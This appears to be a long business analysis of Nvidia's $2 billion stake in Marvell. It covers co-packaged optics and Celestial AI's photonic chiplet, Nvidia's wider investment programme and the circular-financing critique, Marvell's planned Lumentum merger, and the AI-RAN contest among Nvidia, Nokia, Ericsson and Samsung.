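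The change will be gradual because the two ends of a link can be upgraded at different times. In one installation shown on Nvidia's website, a photonic Quantum-X switch connects to GB300 racks that still use plug-in modules. Marvell could keep selling DSPs for the server end of such links for years.

Marvell says it has shipped silicon photonics in high volume since 2017, mainly in modules. It has since designed co-packaged optics for custom accelerators, which are intended to expand a scale-up network from dozens of processors in one rack to hundreds across several. Marvell offers these optical chiplets for accelerators and switches, along with near-packaged optics, which sit on the circuit board close to the processor. That range would suit customers who want custom chips with optical links, whether or not the links carry NVLink traffic.

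### Celestial AI's photonic fabric

Celestial AI gave Marvell an optical chiplet designed specifically for scale-up networks. The chiplet, called Photonic Fabric, goes into the same package as an accelerator or switch. The first version carries 16 terabits per second in each direction. An accelerator sends 14.4 terabits per second over sixth-generation NVLink, so one chiplet would have enough bandwidth for one accelerator. The second version carries 64 terabits per second over the same number of optical channels.

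The chiplet has an electrical chip stacked directly on top of a photonic chip, so the path from each driver to its modulator is very short, and the receiver needs no DSP. Gazettabyte puts the energy use at several picojoules per bit, in the same range as Nvidia's co-packaged switches. At full speed, each picojoule per bit adds 16 watts to the package. Celestial claims that data takes 128 nanoseconds to pass from one GPU to another.

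Celestial and Nvidia use different modulators. Nvidia's are microscopic rings that trap light of a particular wavelength, and a change in voltage shifts that wavelength. Heat shifts it too, so the system has to control the rings' temperature. Celestial uses electro-absorption modulators, which become darker or more transparent as the voltage changes, and says they tolerate heat better. That tolerance could matter in a package beside an accelerator, where temperatures rise and fall with the workload.

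Celestial's design also leaves more room for memory at the edge of a processor. High-speed electrical connections normally have to sit there, but Celestial can put its optical connections underneath the middle of the chip.

Celestial has applied the same idea to a shared memory system. Sixteen modules in one chassis give 16 accelerators access to 33 terabytes of memory, and each module sends and receives 7.2 terabits per second. Celestial claims that 16 GPUs with this memory can outperform 56 without it on recommendation models, which need a lot of memory but relatively little computing. For large language models, it claims that the system supports longer prompts and more users at once, but not that it reduces the number of GPUs.

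An optical chiplet must support the protocol that the accelerators use. Celestial's published list of supported protocols includes UALink, ESUN and CXL, but not NVLink. Converge Digest reports that Celestial's technology also supports proprietary networks, so an NVLink version seems possible, though Nvidia would have to supply the protocol. Marvell had planned to use Celestial's optics with its UALink products. After Marvell cancelled its native UALink switches in December, a role in NVLink would have been more valuable to the company.

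Marvell has given the technology a prominent place in the company. David Lazovsky, who founded and ran Celestial, now heads Marvell's data-centre networking group, according to Albertson (2026) in *AI architectures advance as Marvell powers data centers*.

### Whether Nvidia needs Marvell's optics

Nvidia's and Marvell's products overlap more than would be expected if the deal were about optics. Nvidia designs its own optical engines, has a manufacturer for them and sells them in finished switches. It could buy DSPs from Marvell without owning shares. The published terms of the investment give Nvidia no rights to Celestial's technology and no reserved supply.

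Nvidia could still gain from a second approach to a problem it has not solved. If ring modulators prove hard to keep stable beside a GPU, Celestial's approach might work better. When Marvell agreed to buy Celestial, NAND Research reported that Nvidia and AMD were each evaluating several kinds of photonics. For a company of Nvidia's size, $2 billion is a modest price for a close look at one of them, though the published terms don't guarantee that Nvidia will get one.

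Other suppliers could also compete for the work. In March 2026 Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies behind the Optical Compute Interconnect agreement, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule*. Such agreements are meant to standardise parts so that buyers can get them from several sources. If this one succeeds, Nvidia will depend less on any single maker of optical engines, including Marvell.

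Most of what Nvidia and Marvell disclosed about optics after March concerned their separate products. Marvell may become more important to Nvidia through its $115 billion merger with Lumentum, because Lumentum makes lasers for Nvidia's photonic switches. Uko (2026), in *Marvell to buy Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal*, expects the merger to close in the first half of 2028. But Marvell agreed to the merger seven months after Nvidia invested, so it is weak evidence of what Nvidia wanted in March.

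### Manufacturing and reliability

Co-packaged optics could still arrive later than either company plans. A switch package combines one expensive chip with many optical engines, and one faulty engine can ruin the package. If 32 engines each had a 99% chance of working, only 72% of packages would have no faulty engines. Nvidia therefore tests the engines before attaching them and claims a "guaranteed 100% yield", but the factory still has to discard the bad engines and avoid damaging good ones during assembly.

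Repairs can be harder too. A technician can replace a faulty plug-in module in minutes and lose only the links it carried. Nvidia designed the optical engines in its Ethernet switches to be soldered in place, so a failed engine could mean replacing much more hardware. According to Counterpoint Research, the Quantum-X switch has detachable optical sub-assemblies, which should make repairs easier. Technicians can also reach the external lasers, but each laser module in a Quantum-X switch supplies eight ports, so a single failure could interrupt all eight.

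Nvidia claims that its co-packaged networks are 15 times as reliable as those with plug-in modules; in August 2025 it claimed ten times. The new design has fewer lasers and connectors, which is a sound reason to expect an improvement. However, these are Nvidia's own figures, and Lambda had been running the switches for only about six months by early December. Customers will need several years of use to learn how the parts age.

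The reliability standard is higher in a scale-up network, where one broken link can hold up every accelerator working on the same model. If each of NVL1152's GPUs had 72 optical lanes, enough to match the speed of sixth-generation NVLink, the system would have almost 83,000 lanes. If one lane in a thousand failed each year, one would fail every four or five days. Engineers can add spare lanes and software that routes data around faults, but both add cost.

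Marvell faces the same problems with less experience of this product. Before the acquisition closed, Celestial aimed to deliver samples of its chiplet for accelerators and switches in the second half of 2026 and start volume production in early 2027. Converge Digest reports that Marvell expects Celestial's sales to reach an annual rate of $500 million by the end of fiscal 2028 and $1 billion a year later. TechSpot's *GlobalFoundries and Marvell are scaling up silicon photonics efforts* (2026) reports that Marvell expanded its manufacturing partnership with GlobalFoundries in September 2026. The expanded partnership covers silicon-germanium, a material suited to the fast drivers and amplifiers in optical links.

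The research firm LightCounting is more cautious. According to Gazettabyte, LightCounting does not expect customers to deploy scale-up switches with co-packaged optics until 2028, and it considers the more advanced designs less mature. It also thinks Marvell is unlikely to earn back what it paid for Celestial before 2030.

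## Nvidia's other stakes in suppliers and customers

On 2 March 2026, four weeks before it invested in Marvell, Nvidia put $2 billion into each of two laser makers, Lumentum and Coherent, and promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of their products. These deals support the view that Nvidia invests to secure scarce parts. The published terms of the Marvell deal contain no purchase promise, so Nvidia's motive for that investment is more open to dispute. Critics point to Nvidia's stakes in cloud companies that buy its GPUs, and say it is paying for its own sales.

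### Nine investments in twelve months

The table lists Nvidia's main investments in listed companies from September 2025 to August 2026, by date of announcement.

| Date | Company | Amount | Form | Business terms alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Intel (processors) | $5 billion | Common shares | Intel will connect its processors to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink |
| October 2025 | Nokia (telecoms equipment) | $1 billion | Shares | Joint work on AI in mobile networks |
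| December 2025 | Synopsys (chip-design software) | $2 billion | Common shares | Joint work on engineering software |
| January 2026 | CoreWeave (AI cloud) | $2 billion | Common shares | CoreWeave, a buyer of Nvidia's systems, plans more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 |
| 2 March 2026 | Lumentum (lasers) | $2 billion | Convertible preferred stock | Nvidia will buy billions of dollars of products and has rights to future capacity |
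| 2 March 2026 | Coherent (lasers) | $2 billion | Common shares | Nvidia will buy billions of dollars of products and has rights to future capacity |
| First quarter of 2026 | Nebius (AI cloud) | $2 billion | Warrants | Nebius buys Nvidia's systems |
| 31 March 2026 | Marvell (custom chips and optical parts) | $2 billion | Convertible preferred stock | NVLink Fusion partnership, with no published purchase amount |
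| 31 August 2026 | MediaTek (custom chips) | $3.5 billion | Convertible bonds | MediaTek will design chips that include Nvidia's NVLink chiplet |

Press lists of these investments often disagree. One account called the Marvell deal Nvidia's second $2 billion investment of 2026, when it was at least the fifth. Part of the confusion comes from Form 13F, the quarterly list of American-listed shares that large investors must file. MarketBeat points out that Nvidia's 13F includes its CoreWeave shares but omits its Nebius warrants and its Lumentum and Marvell investments, which are three of the five.

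Nvidia does not itemise its holdings in its quarterly reports, but it does publish totals. It spent $42.4 billion on equity securities in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). The five $2 billion investments account for about $10 billion of this, and most of the rest went into private companies. By the end of July, Nvidia valued its listed stakes at $47.7 billion and its other holdings at $51.2 billion, for a total of $98.9 billion, about two and a half times the January figure.

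The Marvell investment was therefore a small part of a large programme. It was also small relative to Nvidia's revenue, which the company reported as $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, or about $2 billion every day and a half.

The stakes have been profitable so far. Nvidia recorded net gains of $23.7 billion on equity securities in the first half of its fiscal year, or 17% of its profit before tax. Most of these are paper gains, which would reverse if share prices fell.

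### Paying for scarce parts

A laser maker that expands a factory has to spend money years before it can sell the extra output. If demand for AI hardware drops in the meantime, the laser maker is left with idle machines. A customer can reduce that risk by promising to buy the output, and can provide some of the cash by buying shares.

Nvidia (2026) described its Lumentum agreement as nonexclusive, with a "multibillion purchase commitment" and rights to future capacity for advanced laser components. Nvidia's investment was meant to help Lumentum expand its capacity and American manufacturing. Nvidia (2026) announced nearly the same terms for Coherent, covering lasers and optical networking products. Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, said the deal would extend Nvidia's access to several of its product families, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Nvidia Invests US$4 Billion in Photonic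 Technology* (2026).

Nvidia needs these lasers for its co-packaged optics, and TechSpot reports that Coherent is expected to supply very powerful ones. Choosing two suppliers also reduced the risk that trouble at one factory would delay Nvidia's switches.

The shares also give Nvidia some protection against higher prices. If lasers become scarce, Nvidia will pay more for them, but its stakes in their makers should gain value. The protection is limited because Nvidia owns only a few per cent of Lumentum and would pay any price increase on its own orders in full.

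Nvidia secures parts mainly by ordering them, not by buying shares in suppliers. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity. They had reached $390 billion by the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A $2 billion share purchase makes most sense as a way to secure supply when the supplier also needs money to build.

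### The circular-financing charge

CoreWeave rents out computing power from data centres full of Nvidia's GPUs. Critics call Nvidia's $2 billion investment in it "circular financing" because CoreWeave can spend the money on Nvidia's products. If CoreWeave spent all of it on Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia would record $2 billion of revenue and, at a gross margin of about 75%, about $1.5 billion of gross profit. Nvidia would have spent about $500 million overall, the cost of making the hardware, and would still own the shares.

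The sale in this example is genuine, and CoreWeave gets working machines that it can rent out. But Nvidia's sales figures may overstate how much its customers would buy with their own money. A slump in AI spending would also reduce both Nvidia's orders and the value of its stakes in other companies.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that suppliers were funding most of the customers behind the AI boom. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that it did not rely on vendor financing, in which a seller helps its buyers pay. It added that the companies it had invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

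The second part of that reply is a fair answer on CoreWeave, which has large customers of its own. The first part looks weaker after the commitments that Nvidia disclosed in August 2026. Nvidia gives some customers with good credit between 90 days and a year to pay for large data-centre projects. It has also signed $36 billion of what it calls AI cloud agreements. Under these, a cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from it, which in effect guarantees the company a minimum income from that equipment. If the cloud company finds a better price, it can sell the capacity to someone else instead, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks.

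Nvidia made a much larger commitment in support of OpenAI in August, when it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a data-centre campus in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay only after certain defaults, and the guarantees take effect in stages, starting in fiscal 2029. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI infrastructure, with limited exceptions.

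The critics' argument is therefore more convincing for these commitments than for the $2 billion stakes. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses reached $47.5 billion in the October quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. A single $2 billion investment could account for very little of that growth. Promises to rent capacity and guarantee leases could account for more, but Nvidia does not disclose how much of its revenue comes from customers it supports in these ways.

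Questions about Nvidia's accounts grew in November, when the press reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining them. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, writes that the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. Press reports noted a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country, but The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) says it was unclear whether the inquiry concerned that change. Neither article connects the inquiry to Nvidia's investments.

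### Which explanation fits Marvell

The circular-financing charge hardly applies to Marvell. It designs and sells chips and doesn't rent out GPUs, so it has little reason to spend Nvidia's $2 billion on Nvidia's products. In their ordinary trade, money mostly goes from Nvidia to Marvell, because Nvidia buys Marvell's optical parts. The investment could indirectly lead to Nvidia sales if Marvell persuades its customers to build NVLink Fusion racks, but those customers would be spending their own money.

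The supply explanation fits better, though not as well as it fits the laser makers. Nvidia announced no purchase commitment or capacity rights for Marvell, although it had announced both for Lumentum and Coherent four weeks earlier. Marvell also had less need for the cash. Nvidia and Marvell could have an unpublished supply contract, but there is no sign of one on the scale of the laser deals.

The share terms do little to explain why Nvidia chose Marvell, because they seem to come from a template. Lumentum's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes preferred stock with the same rights as Marvell's, and both legal documents refer to section 5.16 of a purchase agreement that neither company attached to its filing. The two deals differ in the business agreements that accompany the shares.

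Marvell most resembles Intel and MediaTek, which also design processors or help others design them, and which also agreed to connect chips to Nvidia's systems through NVLink. Nvidia's investments in these companies seem meant to encourage them to spend engineering time on its technology. This is a milder form of influence than critics usually have in mind. Marvell's later agreement with Google suggests that Marvell remained free to work for Nvidia's competitors.

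Nvidia's influence could be greater across the whole group than at any one company. A start-up designing a rival accelerator might use software from Synopsys, hire Marvell or MediaTek to finish the chip, and buy lasers from Lumentum or Coherent. Nvidia has invested in all five. It could benefit even if they all accepted the start-up's business, as long as they gave Nvidia's products priority when engineers or factory space ran short. They might do this anyway for their largest customer, so it would be hard to tell how much the shareholdings mattered.

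### Marvell's agreement to buy Lumentum

The supply explanation became more relevant to Marvell on 1 November 2026, when the company agreed to buy Lumentum. Lumentum's shareholders would receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each Lumentum share. *Marvell to buy Nvidia-backed Lumentum in a $115bn all-stock deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the companies valued the offer at about $1,132 a share, or $115 billion including debt. Existing Marvell shareholders would own about 67% of the combined company and Lumentum's about 33%. Murphy would remain chairman and chief executive, and three Lumentum directors would join Marvell's board.

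The $115 billion figure was already out of date when the companies announced it. They had calculated it from share prices before news of the talks leaked, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. Dina cites a Bloomberg estimate that Marvell was worth $172.2 billion at the close on Friday 30 October, which works out at roughly $196 a share. The offer's terms imply about $252 a share. At $196, the offer was worth about $882 for each Lumentum share, 22% less than the advertised price. Marvell's shares fell about another 5% on the Monday morning. The number of Marvell shares on offer is fixed, so the offer's value will change with Marvell's share price until the merger closes.

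Both boards have approved the merger, but shareholders and regulators must still approve it. On 1 December Marvell said it would file a Form S-4 that day. The form registers the new shares with the SEC and gives both companies' shareholders the information they need to vote.

When they announced the deal, the companies expected to close it in the first half of 2028. By December, Murphy was "increasingly optimistic" about finishing by the end of 2027, TechPowerUp reports. He cited support from customers, Marvell's record of closing acquisitions early and a "lack of competitive overlap" between the companies. Even the faster timetable allows 14 months, which suggests Marvell expects detailed reviews, probably in several countries.

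If the merger goes through, Marvell should take over Lumentum's supply agreement with Nvidia. Marvell would then have the large purchase commitment that its own March deal lacked. Nvidia would depend on Marvell for some of the lasers in its photonic switches, although Coherent would remain a second source. Nvidia and Marvell would both have more to lose from a dispute than they do now.

### Nvidia's share of the combined company

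Nvidia would own stock in the combined company through both investments. It bought 2,876,415 Lumentum preferred shares at $695.31 each, and each one converts into a single common share. The merger would therefore give it:

2,876,415 × 4.5 = about 12.94 million Marvell shares

21.78 million + 12.94 million = about 34.72 million shares in total

Marvell expects to have about 922 million shares in the quarter ending in January 2027, counting Nvidia's preferred stock and employees' share awards. If those shares make up 67% of the combined company, it will have about 1,376 million shares, and Nvidia will own 2.5% of it.

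Nvidia would own about 2.5% of the merged company, almost the same percentage as it owns of Marvell today. Its Marvell stake alone would shrink to 1.6%, but the shares it receives for its Lumentum stake would add 0.9%. The total could change slightly if Marvell issues or buys back shares before the merger closes.

| | Marvell stake | Shares received for Lumentum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Nvidia paid | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
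| Number of Marvell shares | 21.78 million | 12.94 million | 34.72 million |
| Cost per Marvell share | $91.84 | $154.51 | $115.20 |
| Value at $251.56, the price in the offer | $5.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Value at about $196, the price on 30 October | $4.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |

The last row is the better guide to what Nvidia could have sold the shares for in early November. Even at that price, it had a paper profit of $2.8 billion on the two investments.

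Nvidia might also gain the right to vote for Marvell's directors. Under the terms of Lumentum's preferred stock, this merger would count as a liquidation because Lumentum's shareholders would own less than half of the combined company. Nvidia would then be paid like Lumentum's common shareholders, probably in ordinary Marvell stock. Its 12.94 million votes would be less than 1% of the total, too few to elect a director. Nvidia might need antitrust clearance before it could accept the stock.

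In the meantime, Nvidia can vote on the merger as a shareholder of both companies, with roughly 3% of the votes at Lumentum and 2.4% at Marvell. Those votes would affect the outcome only if the result were very close.

### Competition concerns

Competition authorities have resisted Nvidia's minority stakes less than its attempts to buy whole companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's takeover of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up two months later. The FTC cleared Nvidia's investment in Intel in December 2025, even though it made Nvidia a large shareholder in a competitor.

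In its February 2025 annual report, Nvidia said that authorities in the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea had requested information about its business, including how it allocated scarce GPUs and its investments in companies that develop AI models. The requests did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing, and they came before the Marvell deal.

The clearest public objection to Nvidia's investments concerned OpenAI. After Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, antitrust lawyers told Reuters that Nvidia might offer OpenAI better prices or faster deliveries than OpenAI's competitors. Nvidia replied that its investments would not affect supply to other customers. The objection is hard to apply to Marvell, because Marvell does not compete with Nvidia's customers for GPUs.

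A similar concern about the laser makers would be more serious. Nvidia has rights to future capacity at both Lumentum and Coherent, and other companies developing co-packaged optics need lasers too. If supply is tight, Nvidia's reserved share could leave its competitors waiting. But both agreements are nonexclusive, and Nvidia's money should help the suppliers produce more lasers for everyone. The net effect depends on how much of the new capacity Nvidia has reserved, which the companies have not published.

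Marvell's merger with Lumentum would not cost customers a choice between competing products because, as Murphy noted, the two companies' products do not overlap. But regulators also examine whether a company that owns an important part could favour its own customers. Marvell sells DSPs for optical modules, and Lumentum makes lasers for them. A module maker that buys its DSPs from Broadcom could reasonably ask whether it would still get Lumentum's lasers on the same terms. Marvell could address that concern by promising regulators to keep supplying everyone, a common condition in mergers between suppliers of different parts.

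## AI-RAN and the telecom side of the deal

Nokia builds mobile base stations around chips that it developed with Marvell, and Nvidia wants Nokia to use GPUs instead. Nvidia bought about 3% of Nokia in October 2025, partly to speed up that change. Five months later, Nvidia invested in Marvell, and their partnership includes mobile networks. Marvell was partnering with a company whose GPUs could replace Marvell's radio chips.

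The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects to phones by radio. AI-RAN runs it on the same hardware as AI models. Some of these models would improve the radio connection, while others would serve outside customers, such as robot operators, who want computing power close to their machines.

Nvidia and Marvell said they would "transform" telecom networks into AI infrastructure, according to TelecomTV's *Nvidia bolsters AI infrastructure pitch with $2bn stake in Marvell*. They promised optical links and silicon photonics, which Marvell sells, for operators' data centres, but named only Nvidia's Aerial platform for the RAN.

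### How a base station divides its work

A modern base station has three parts. The radio unit sits beside the antennas and sends and receives the signal. The distributed unit, usually nearby, does most of the time-sensitive calculation. The central unit handles less urgent work and can serve many sites from further away.

The most demanding calculations are in Layer 1, which turns data into radio signals and back. In a common arrangement called split 7.2, the radio unit does the lower part of Layer 1 and the distributed unit does the upper part, as RCR Wireless News explains. The distributed unit also handles Layer 2, which decides when each phone may send and receive.

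Beamforming is one of the most computationally demanding tasks in Layer 1. A massive MIMO radio has dozens of antennas, and each sends a slightly different version of the signal. The waves add up at the intended phone and largely cancel out elsewhere, so several phones can use the same frequency at once. The base station calculates each antenna's signal by multiplying every data stream by a weight and adding the results.

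Suppose a radio has 64 antennas and sends 16 streams. A 100-megahertz 5G channel typically has 3,276 narrow frequencies, and the radio sends a new symbol on each of them 28,000 times a second. The number of multiplications is:

64 × 16 × 3,276 × 28,000 = about 94 billion per second

These multiplications use complex numbers, so each takes about four ordinary multiplications. The base station must also keep recalculating the weights as phones move.

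The other heavy task is error correction. The sender adds extra bits calculated from the data, and the receiver uses them to find and repair bits that noise has damaged. Decoding is harder than encoding because the receiver has to check its guesses against one another, often over several rounds. It has only a few milliseconds to do this before it must tell the sender whether to resend the data.

### Three kinds of chip for the job

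A custom baseband chip has circuits built specifically for these tasks, so it wastes little power. But it costs a lot to design, and the market is small. Global sales of RAN equipment fell from $45 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in IEEE Techblog's *Marvell shrinking share of the RAN custom silicon market*.

General-purpose CPUs spread their design costs over a much larger market. Intel adds an error-correction circuit to its telecom CPUs. AMD has no direct equivalent but offers up to 84 cores, compared with Intel's 72, according to IEEE Techblog's *RAN Silicon Rethink- Part II*. Samsung says it has run all of Layer 1 on AMD's CPUs without a separate accelerator.

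GPUs suit the repetitive arithmetic of beamforming and can run larger AI models than most radio chips can. Their drawbacks are power use and dependence on Nvidia's CUDA.

| | Custom baseband chip | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it handles Layer 1 | Dedicated circuits and signal-processing cores | Software, sometimes with a circuit for error correction | Software on many small cores |
| Main advantage | Low power use | Software can move between suppliers | Radio work and AI models can share a chip |
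| Main drawback | High design cost for a small market | May need help with the heaviest tasks | Power use and dependence on CUDA |
| Main supporter among equipment makers | Ericsson | Samsung | Nokia |

### Marvell's radio chips

Marvell sells custom baseband chips under the name OCTEON Fusion. Its ordinary OCTEON processors handle Layer 2 and above, and the Fusion models add signal-processing cores and accelerators for Layer 1, according to TechInsights' *Marvell Adds Fusion Models to Octeon 10*. AnandTech's *Marvell Announces OCTEON Fusion and OCTEON TX2 5G Infrastructure Processors* describes an earlier 5G version with 42 signal-processing cores and fixed circuits for encoding and decoding.

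The latest generation, OCTEON 10 Fusion, also has Arm processor cores and a small AI engine that can help with beamforming. The chip can work in either the radio unit or the distributed unit. Marvell says networks that use its Fusion chips connect more than half of the world's mobile subscribers.

Nokia uses customised OCTEON designs in ReefShark, its family of base-station chips. Samsung uses OCTEON Fusion in its traditional base stations, especially those with massive MIMO. These two customers account for much of Marvell's position in the market, because Ericsson and Huawei develop their own chips.

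Before Nvidia invested in Nokia, Marvell's sales to telephone carriers had fallen from almost $1.1 billion in fiscal 2023, more than 18% of its revenue, to $338.2 million in fiscal 2025, less than 6%. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026 they rose 88% from a year earlier to $436.3 million, about half as much as in the same period of fiscal 2024.

Samsung is moving away from custom chips because of cost. According to *RAN Silicon Rethink*, it has about 53,000 "virtual" RAN sites, which run on ordinary servers. Alok Shah, a Samsung network executive, said the company still sold purpose-built equipment but that it was "a matter of time" before such equipment disappeared. Samsung told the trade publication Light Reading that it still worked with Marvell but was also developing alternatives, including its own chips.

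### Nvidia's Aerial software and ARC-Pro computer

Aerial is Nvidia's software for running a 5G network on GPUs, and the Aerial RAN Computer (ARC) is the hardware designed for it. ARC-1, an early version, had a lot of equipment for a single cell site: two Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, according to IEEE Techblog's *RAN silicon rethink* (2025).

Nvidia introduced ARC-Pro in October 2025 alongside its investment in Nokia. It has a smaller Blackwell GPU, and the whole system draws about 300 watts, according to ABI Research. Operators can install it in a Dell server or use Nokia's version, a card that plugs into the AirScale base stations they already have. The card lets Nvidia sell to operators that don't want to replace a whole base station.

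Power could still be a problem. A Marvell engineer told Data Center Knowledge that a chip in a RAN cabinet without active cooling must use 60 watts or less. ARC-Pro uses 300 watts, five times as much, although that figure is for a complete system rather than one chip. A system running continuously at 300 watts uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours a year. An operator with 10,000 of them would need about 26 gigawatt-hours a year, offset by whatever the old equipment had used.

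In October 2026 Nvidia added two larger ARC designs for sites where one computer serves many radios. 凤凰网's *英伟达联手诺基亚推进AI-RAN，T-Mobile完成全球首次商用网络通话* (2026) reports that the designs use server GPUs with either Nvidia's Vera CPU or x86 processors. Centralising the work makes cooling easier and lets quiet and busy cells share a GPU, but it requires fast links to every radio, which not all operators have.

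### Nokia's timetable and performance claims

When Nvidia invested, Nokia expected trials in 2026, the first commercial deployments in 2027 and large-scale availability in 2028. By December 2026 it was broadly on schedule. In July it launched a commercial platform with three forms of hardware: the AirScale card, a standalone unit and servers from other companies. It planned pilots for the end of the year and sales in 2027, according to Nokia's *The Future of RAN* (2026).

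Nokia's main selling point is that AI can let networks carry more data over the same radio spectrum. Nokia and Nvidia are applying AI to channel estimation, in which a base station works out how buildings and other obstacles have distorted a signal. They are also using it for beamforming and for choosing which phones can share a frequency, according to RF Globalnet's *Nokia Advances AI-RAN Toward Commercial Deployment And Physical AI*.

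Nokia says it has already shown a gain of more than 20%. It promises 50% by 2027 and over 100% by 2028, though AI News points out that these two figures are targets. A 100% gain would let an operator double its capacity without buying more spectrum, which could justify an expensive GPU, but a 20% gain is harder to sell if cheaper chips can deliver much of it.

### Whether Marvell's chips will survive alongside GPUs

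Nokia has a contract with Marvell for custom silicon until the mid-2030s, according to IEEE ComSoc. Pallavi Mahajan, Nokia's technology chief, said the company had built a software layer that would let the same programs run on Marvell's chips, x86 servers or GPUs. In its July launch, Nokia said that "AI-accelerated merchant silicon from Marvell" would support the AirScale upgrade.

However, Nokia's plans beyond that upgrade favour Nvidia. Nokia told Light Reading that the new GPU products could last well into the 6G era but its current Marvell-based hardware could not, according to IEEE Techblog's *Nokia’s new AI-RAN platform and Standalone AI-RAN node with Nvidia GPUs*. Maintaining separate software for Marvell and Nvidia would also raise costs. The shared layer should reduce them, but Layer 1 code usually has to be tuned for each chip to run fast enough.

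Marvell seems to have looked for a way to make radio chips profitable without designing a new one for each customer. In spring 2026 it was pitching "one chip to rule the RAN", according to the headline of a Light Reading article cited by IEEE ComSoc. Light Reading had reported in January that Marvell appeared concerned about its return on chips made for individual equipment makers. Selling one design to several equipment makers would spread the cost, but Ericsson prefers its own silicon and Samsung is moving to CPUs, which would leave Marvell with few large customers for a shared chip.

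Nvidia does not appear to have started the decline in Marvell's carrier business, but it could make that decline harder to reverse. Marvell's carrier revenue fell most sharply before the Nokia deal, and Samsung is leaving mainly for Intel's CPUs. Nokia is the customer Nvidia is most directly persuading to switch. Marvell's business is most exposed in the distributed unit, because ARC-Pro does the same processing. Custom chips should stay in use longer in the radio unit, where power and heat matter more.

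### The reported 6G radio chip

In June 2026 Light Reading reported that Nvidia wanted to enter the radio unit too. Its sources described a GPU-based chip for 6G radios, and Nvidia said GPUs would become "essential" in more advanced radios. The chip would take over part of Layer 1 inside the radio, according to SendTech Times' *Nvidia 6G Radio Chip Plan Moves AI-RAN Into Telecom Edge*. That would threaten Marvell's custom chips in the part of the base station where their advantage is clearest.

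Nvidia denied planning custom silicon for 6G radio units, according to ABI Research, which also thought the plan unlikely. Nvidia normally sells programmable platforms, and GPUs have not shown the performance a radio unit needs. Nvidia would also need an equipment maker to build a radio around the chip. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung would have little reason to help, because control of their silicon is, in ABI's view, the most profitable part of their mobile businesses.

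Nvidia's denial is compatible with its comment about GPUs in radios, because the company could supply a standard GPU or license a design to someone else. If the idea develops, ABI thinks the most likely result would be a semi-custom chip, with Marvell providing the radio and signal-processing expertise and Nvidia the computing platform. This is the best argument that the partnership could help Marvell's radio business. But it would take years, because the industry does not expect to finish the technical standards for 6G radios until around 2030.

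### Ericsson's and Samsung's choices

Ericsson argues that it doesn't need Nvidia. Michael Begley, who runs its RAN computing business, says 30 years of improving its own chips have given Ericsson lower costs than a newcomer could match. Its engineers also argue that AI models in the RAN must be small because large ones would respond too slowly, according to IEEE Techblog's *AI-RAN Reality Check* (2026), and small models don't need a large GPU.

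In June 2026 Ericsson began selling AI software for its existing chips. It claims up to 20% higher download speeds and up to 10% better use of spectrum, based on more than 15 live deployments. These are Ericsson's own best results, but they make it harder for Nokia to show that a GPU gives operators enough extra capacity to justify the cost of the hardware and electricity.

Ericsson's other objection is lock-in. It says it could move most of its virtual RAN software, which is written for Intel's CPUs, to AMD or Arm processors with small changes, but could not do the same with Layer 1 code written for CUDA. Nokia hopes to reuse its code on other companies' GPUs and eventually on CPUs, but Nvidia has few GPU competitors, so this flexibility would be of limited use for now.

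ABI Research had expected Ericsson to announce a partnership with Nvidia before the Mobile World Congress trade fair in March 2026, but at the fair Begley was still defending Ericsson's own approach. Samsung has taken a middle course. It demonstrated AI beamforming on a GPU, but says Intel's latest CPUs also have enough capacity to run AI models. Its customers have not pushed for a second type of processor.

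### Whether operators want AI-RAN

Nvidia said that by October 2026 nearly 20 operators had publicly announced AI-RAN work based on Nokia's software and Nvidia's ARC. In Bellevue, Washington, T-Mobile made the first AI-RAN call on a commercial network, using an ARC server, massive MIMO equipment and ordinary smartphones. In Finland, Elisa ran voice, mobile data and video analysis on one ARC system in an outdoor test. BT and Deutsche Telekom plan field trials in 2027.

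These tests show that the technology works, but not that operators will buy it in volume. In November, T-Mobile promised another test without naming the supplier or any performance targets. *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end* (de Looper, 2026) treated GPU economics as a benchmark still to be met.

On 1 December Nokia announced a test with Nvidia and T-Mobile at a stadium in Los Angeles. The system analysed live video to count vehicles and find parking spaces. It also ran vision and voice models for delivery robots, and responded about twice as fast as a distant cloud. That speedup is useful for a moving robot, but much of it probably came from having a computer nearby, which an operator could install without using it to run the radio network. Some operators think AI services could run in their core networks instead, where fewer, larger computers would still respond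 quickly enough.

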